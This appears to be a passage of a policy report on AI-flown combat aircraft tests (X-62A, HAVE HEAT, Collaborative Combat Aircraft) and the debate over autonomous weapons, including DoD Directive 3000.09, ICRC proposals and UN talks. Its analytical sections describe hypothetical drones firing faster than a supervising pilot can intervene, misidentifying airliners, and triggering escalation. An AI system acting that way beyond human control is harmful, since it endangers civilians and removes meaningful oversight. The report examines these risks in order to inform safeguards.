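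Valpiani also said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could fly because humans on board could override the software. An uncrewed aircraft needs another safeguard, and the 21 flights did not test one.

### What became of the L-39 dogfights

DARPA had hired Calspan to convert L-39 trainers for live dogfights over Lake Ontario, and Javorsek was still expecting two of them in September 2022. The 2023 dogfights took place at Edwards instead. All demonstrations of autonomous combat maneuvers that year were in the X-62A, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), and DARPA's later summary describes the 2024 demonstrations in the same way. The X-62A had replaced the L-39s. DARPA's summaries do not explain the change, and it is unclear how far Calspan got with the conversions. The X-62A, an F-16,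 was an obvious substitute because it was available, had already flown AI agents, and was closer to the aircraft that the agents had trained to fly.

In a related test in 2024, Lockheed Martin and the Iowa laboratory put a human "battle manager" aboard an L-39, who used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. The two L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons, according to Lockheed's news release, as reported by the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024). This was close to the division of labor that ACE had proposed. In April 2024, Hefron had named dogfighting by a human and an AI together as a milestone that ACE had yet to reach.

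### Real sensor data

In the 2020 contest, the agents always had the enemy's exact position. The Air Force began to remove that advantage in April 2026, in a series of X-62A tests called HAVE HEAT. An AI agent used live data from a Lockheed infrared sensor pod to fly 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, which draws on an Air Force press release. An infrared sensor detects heat, so it can track an aircraft without revealing its own position as a radar would.

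These flights only partly address the objection about perfect information. An intercept requires the AI to find and reach another aircraft, which is simpler than outfighting one. The count of 27 also means little without knowing how many attempts there were, how accurate the tracking was, and how hard the T-38 tried to escape. A companion experiment tested constraints meant to keep an outside developer's agent within limits the operator set. The Air Force plans to add a radar and more computing power to the X-62A, which would allow tests with several sensors at once.

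### Drones under a pilot's direction

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed US Air Force jets meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. Two prototypes, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, are flying. Their software has two layers, which Shield AI (2026) calls platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy, and mission autonomy, which makes the tactical decisions.

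The first demonstration of a fighter pilot commanding a drone used an older model, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger. An F-22 pilot directed it from a tablet over Nevada on October 21, 2025, according to a company press release reported in Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Ground operators controlled the prototypes first. In a test reported in February 2026, the YFQ-42A carried out an operator's commands for more than four hours, according to Military Times (2026). Crewed fighters flew beside both prototypes that summer but did not control them.

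In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The Air Force's own announcement, quoted by D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, describes the pilot as "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A," whose software then flew dynamic maneuvers and carried out simulated combat tasks. The test showed that the link and the division of labor between pilot and software worked with one drone. Directing several drones in a fight, when some may be out of contact, is much harder for the pilot.

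Later that month, several CCAs controlled by Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first such flight. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, dates it to October 26 and attributes the account to Shield AI. The company has an interest in presenting the flight well, so its account is weaker evidence than the Air Force's statement about the F-22. Unlike the dogfights, the flight moves the testing toward the kind of air combat that matters most today, but carrying out a tactic is easier than making it work against an enemy who is jamming the radios and shooting back.

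Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026, after the Air Force chose Shield AI as a supplier of mission autonomy, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, but it is unclear whether Hivemind contains any of the code or training behind the Heron agent that won the 2020 contest. Even if it does, most of what a CCA needs to do would have required new work, because that agent learned to win a one-on-one gunfight.

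The CCA tests also change what it means for a pilot to trust the software. In ACE's design, the pilot sat inside the aircraft that the AI was flying, felt every turn and could take the controls. An F-22 pilot directing a drone flies one aircraft and gives orders to another, which may be many miles away. Two of the Iowa researchers' signals, takeovers and glances at the autonomy, would have to be replaced, for example by how often the pilot cancels an order or checks the drone's position on a screen. In a simulator study of 28 people, some of them pilots, Scielzo and coauthors at the training company CAE found measures that predicted both trust and performance, drawn partly from participants' interactions with the display and readings from a wrist-worn device. Whether such measures would work in a fighter cockpit is still unknown, and the answer affects how many drones one pilot can safely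 direct.

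## The debate over autonomous weapons

Skill at flying an aircraft is weak evidence of good judgment about whether to fire from it. ACE tested flying skill. In every fight, the other aircraft was identified as the enemy from the start, and the agents' weapons were simulated.

After riding in the X-62A in May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall treated the AI's flying as a reason to trust it with weapons. During the flight of about an hour, the AI maneuvered against a crewed F-16 and came within 1,000 feet of it. According to Fortune, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, and that not having the technology would be "a security risk." The flight gave him good reason to trust the AI's maneuvering, but it did not test whether the AI could tell an enemy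 fighter from an airliner or a friendly jet.

US policy treats flying an aircraft and selecting its targets differently. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to unarmed aircraft, however much of the flying their software does. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, explains that an armed aircraft's category depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects them itself. A drone could therefore fly itself and even choose when to shoot, and still be semi-autonomous if an operator had selected the target.

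### Speed and the supervising pilot

Suppose a pilot supervises an armed drone that selects its own targets, and the pilot can cancel any shot. The drone meets a fighter head on, and the two close at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. If the drone signals that it is about to fire when the fighter is 3,000 feet away, the limit of gun range in the 2020 contest, the aircraft will be 500 feet apart 1.4 seconds later. In that time the pilot has to notice the signal, work out which aircraft it refers to, judge whether that aircraft is a lawful target, and get a cancellation to the drone. A signal at two miles would leave a little over four seconds before the gun came into range. A pilot who is also flying a jet will probably let nearly every shot go ahead, so the pilot would be "on the loop" only as a formality.

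Missiles allow more time. At the same closing speed, aircraft 20 miles apart take a minute to meet. But at that distance the pilot usually can't see the target and may depend on the drone's own sensors. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the pilot's display may well show a bomber too.

A pilot keeps more control by selecting the target before the close fight begins and leaving only the timing of the shot to the drone. This works well for a single aircraft but less well for a group. The Pentagon lists a "particular flight of enemy aircraft" among the groups an operator can select. Just Security illustrates the difficulty with a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby. Aircraft scatter faster than tanks.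 Two fighters flying directly away from each other at 500 miles per hour are more than 16 miles apart after a minute, and other aircraft may have come between them.

### The case for restriction

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, holds that those laws require human judgments about each attack. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also recognize when the law protects an enemy who is out of the fight, such as a pilot who has bailed out of a stricken aircraft. Software that matches sensor readings to a target profile has no obvious way to weigh military advantage against civilian deaths.

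Russia's delegate gave the usual reply at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript. The delegate argued that existing law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that human control ensures compliance, and that each state should choose the form of control. The argument is somewhat persuasive for air combat. An enemy fighter is a military target by its nature, and over open sea a commander can make most of the legal judgments before the drone takes off. The argument is weaker near airline routes, or over cities where wreckage can fall on people. And if each state chooses its own form of control, other states have no common standard for judging whether that control is adequate. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

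Another worry is who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on something else. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command."

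A government can assign responsibility by rule, but it is hard to blame a commander fairly for something he or she could not have foreseen, and the behavior of learned software is difficult to foresee. Some of ACE's agents surprised the test team, and the developers changed the software overnight. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring a new senior review when changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms or targets take it outside the original approval, though someone still has to decide when retraining has changed a network that much.

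Fast machines might also escalate a conflict. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, which Paul Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, argues that the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias, could raise the risk of unintended escalation. If two countries' drones patrolled the same disputed airspace, one drone might treat a hard turn as the start of an attack and fire. The others might fire back, and both sides could lose several aircraft before either government knew anything had happened.

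The best reply is that nobody has died at that point, so both governments have less reason to retaliate. This is plausible when drones fight each other, but the same mistake against a crewed aircraft would be much more dangerous. Requiring a person to authorize the first shot in a crisis would reduce the risk, though a side that waited for permission might lose the opening exchange.

### The case for development

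Drones put fewer pilots at risk. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, lists protecting troops among AI's military benefits. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Both claims could be true, since a government that expects no casualties of its own has one less reason to avoid war.

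Taking the pilot out of the cockpit protects the pilot equally well whether the drone fires on its own or needs a remote pilot's approval. The safety argument therefore supports autonomous firing mainly when the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that needs approval then has to withdraw or risk being shot down without firing.

Kendall's "security risk" remark is part of a different argument, that rivals may build these weapons whatever the United States does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also discusses this possibility. There is some evidence that Russia has already built one. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can apparently find, select and attack targets without a radio link.

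The ICRC replies that early treaties can work, citing the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed before the weapons were widely used (ICRC, 2026). The precedent is not very close, because armies could give up blinding lasers and still fight in much the same way, whereas a drone that can keep fighting through jamming may have a large advantage. The rivalry argument also justifies research and defenses better than it justifies every use, since an air force can prepare for an enemy's autonomous fighters without letting its own fighters choose targets.

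Supporters also expect machines to make fewer errors. The White House memorandum states that AI can enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians, and Russia made a similar claim in Geneva. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and in the 2020 simulator it aimed far better than a person. But accurate aim doesn't protect civilians if the target is misidentified. Early in the 2026 war in Iran, NOTUS reports, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. An autonomous weapon using the same data could make the same mistake. The claim may prove true for some tasks, but the published ACE results don't test it because they include no error rates for identifying targets.

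### Limits short of a ban

Scharre, who defended the AI's head-on tactic in the 2020 contest, considers a total ban unrealistic but argues that governments need narrower safeguards. Compliance with a ban would be hard to check, which supports his view. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to decide whether to engage. An inspector can't tell by looking at such a drone whether it needs permission to fire, and its owner could probably change that with a software update.

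The ICRC has proposed a set of limits since 2021. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon outright: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed to attack people. For the rest, it recommends these restrictions:

- Targets should be objects that are military by nature.
- Operators should limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates.
- Forces should use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
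- A person should supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

An AI fighter would fit these limits better than many other autonomous weapons. Warplanes are military by nature, and a commander can confine a drone to a block of airspace for a set time. An enemy jet usually has a person inside, but the weapon's target is the aircraft. Predictability is harder to establish because it requires testing, and the X-62A made only 21 flights. Timely intervention is harder still, and the drone with the 1.4-second warning would fail that requirement.

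### The rules in December 2026

Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the original 2012 version, and the January 2023 revision kept the same approach. The directive's central rule is that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Pentagon has not given "appropriate" a fixed meaning because, it says, the right level depends on the situation. The official who told NOTUS that the directive always keeps a human operator in the loop described a stricter rule than the one in the text.

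| Category | Operator's role | Example in air combat | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group | A pilot assigns an enemy fighter to a drone | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop the weapon | A drone shoots at missiles that approach it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | A drone patrols an area and attacks aircraft it classifies as hostile | Yes |

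In the senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones against "materiel" targets. An incoming missile clearly counts as materiel, but it is less certain whether the crewed fighter that launched it does, and this matters for armed drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticized the directive for allowing waivers and for not covering the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone use.

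The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. But in June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, which implies that it was still in effect. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Horowitz, who worked on that text at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he urged Congress to put human decisions about force into law.

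A Senate committee has proposed something close to that. Its June 2026 draft defense bill would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and allow operators to intervene. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, which would supply some of the missing evidence on errors. Much of the checking would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

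Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations.

International rules are further behind. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On September 4, 2026, its expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements include human judgment and control, responsibility, and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

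By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. At the review conference in November, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, they promised further talks to develop rules within two years, but Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel as opponents, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any new rules will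 be binding.

The United States and China made a looser commitment the same month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Neither wording specifies whether a person must select the target, approve the shot or only supervise, so both governments could claim to comply while flying very different weapons.
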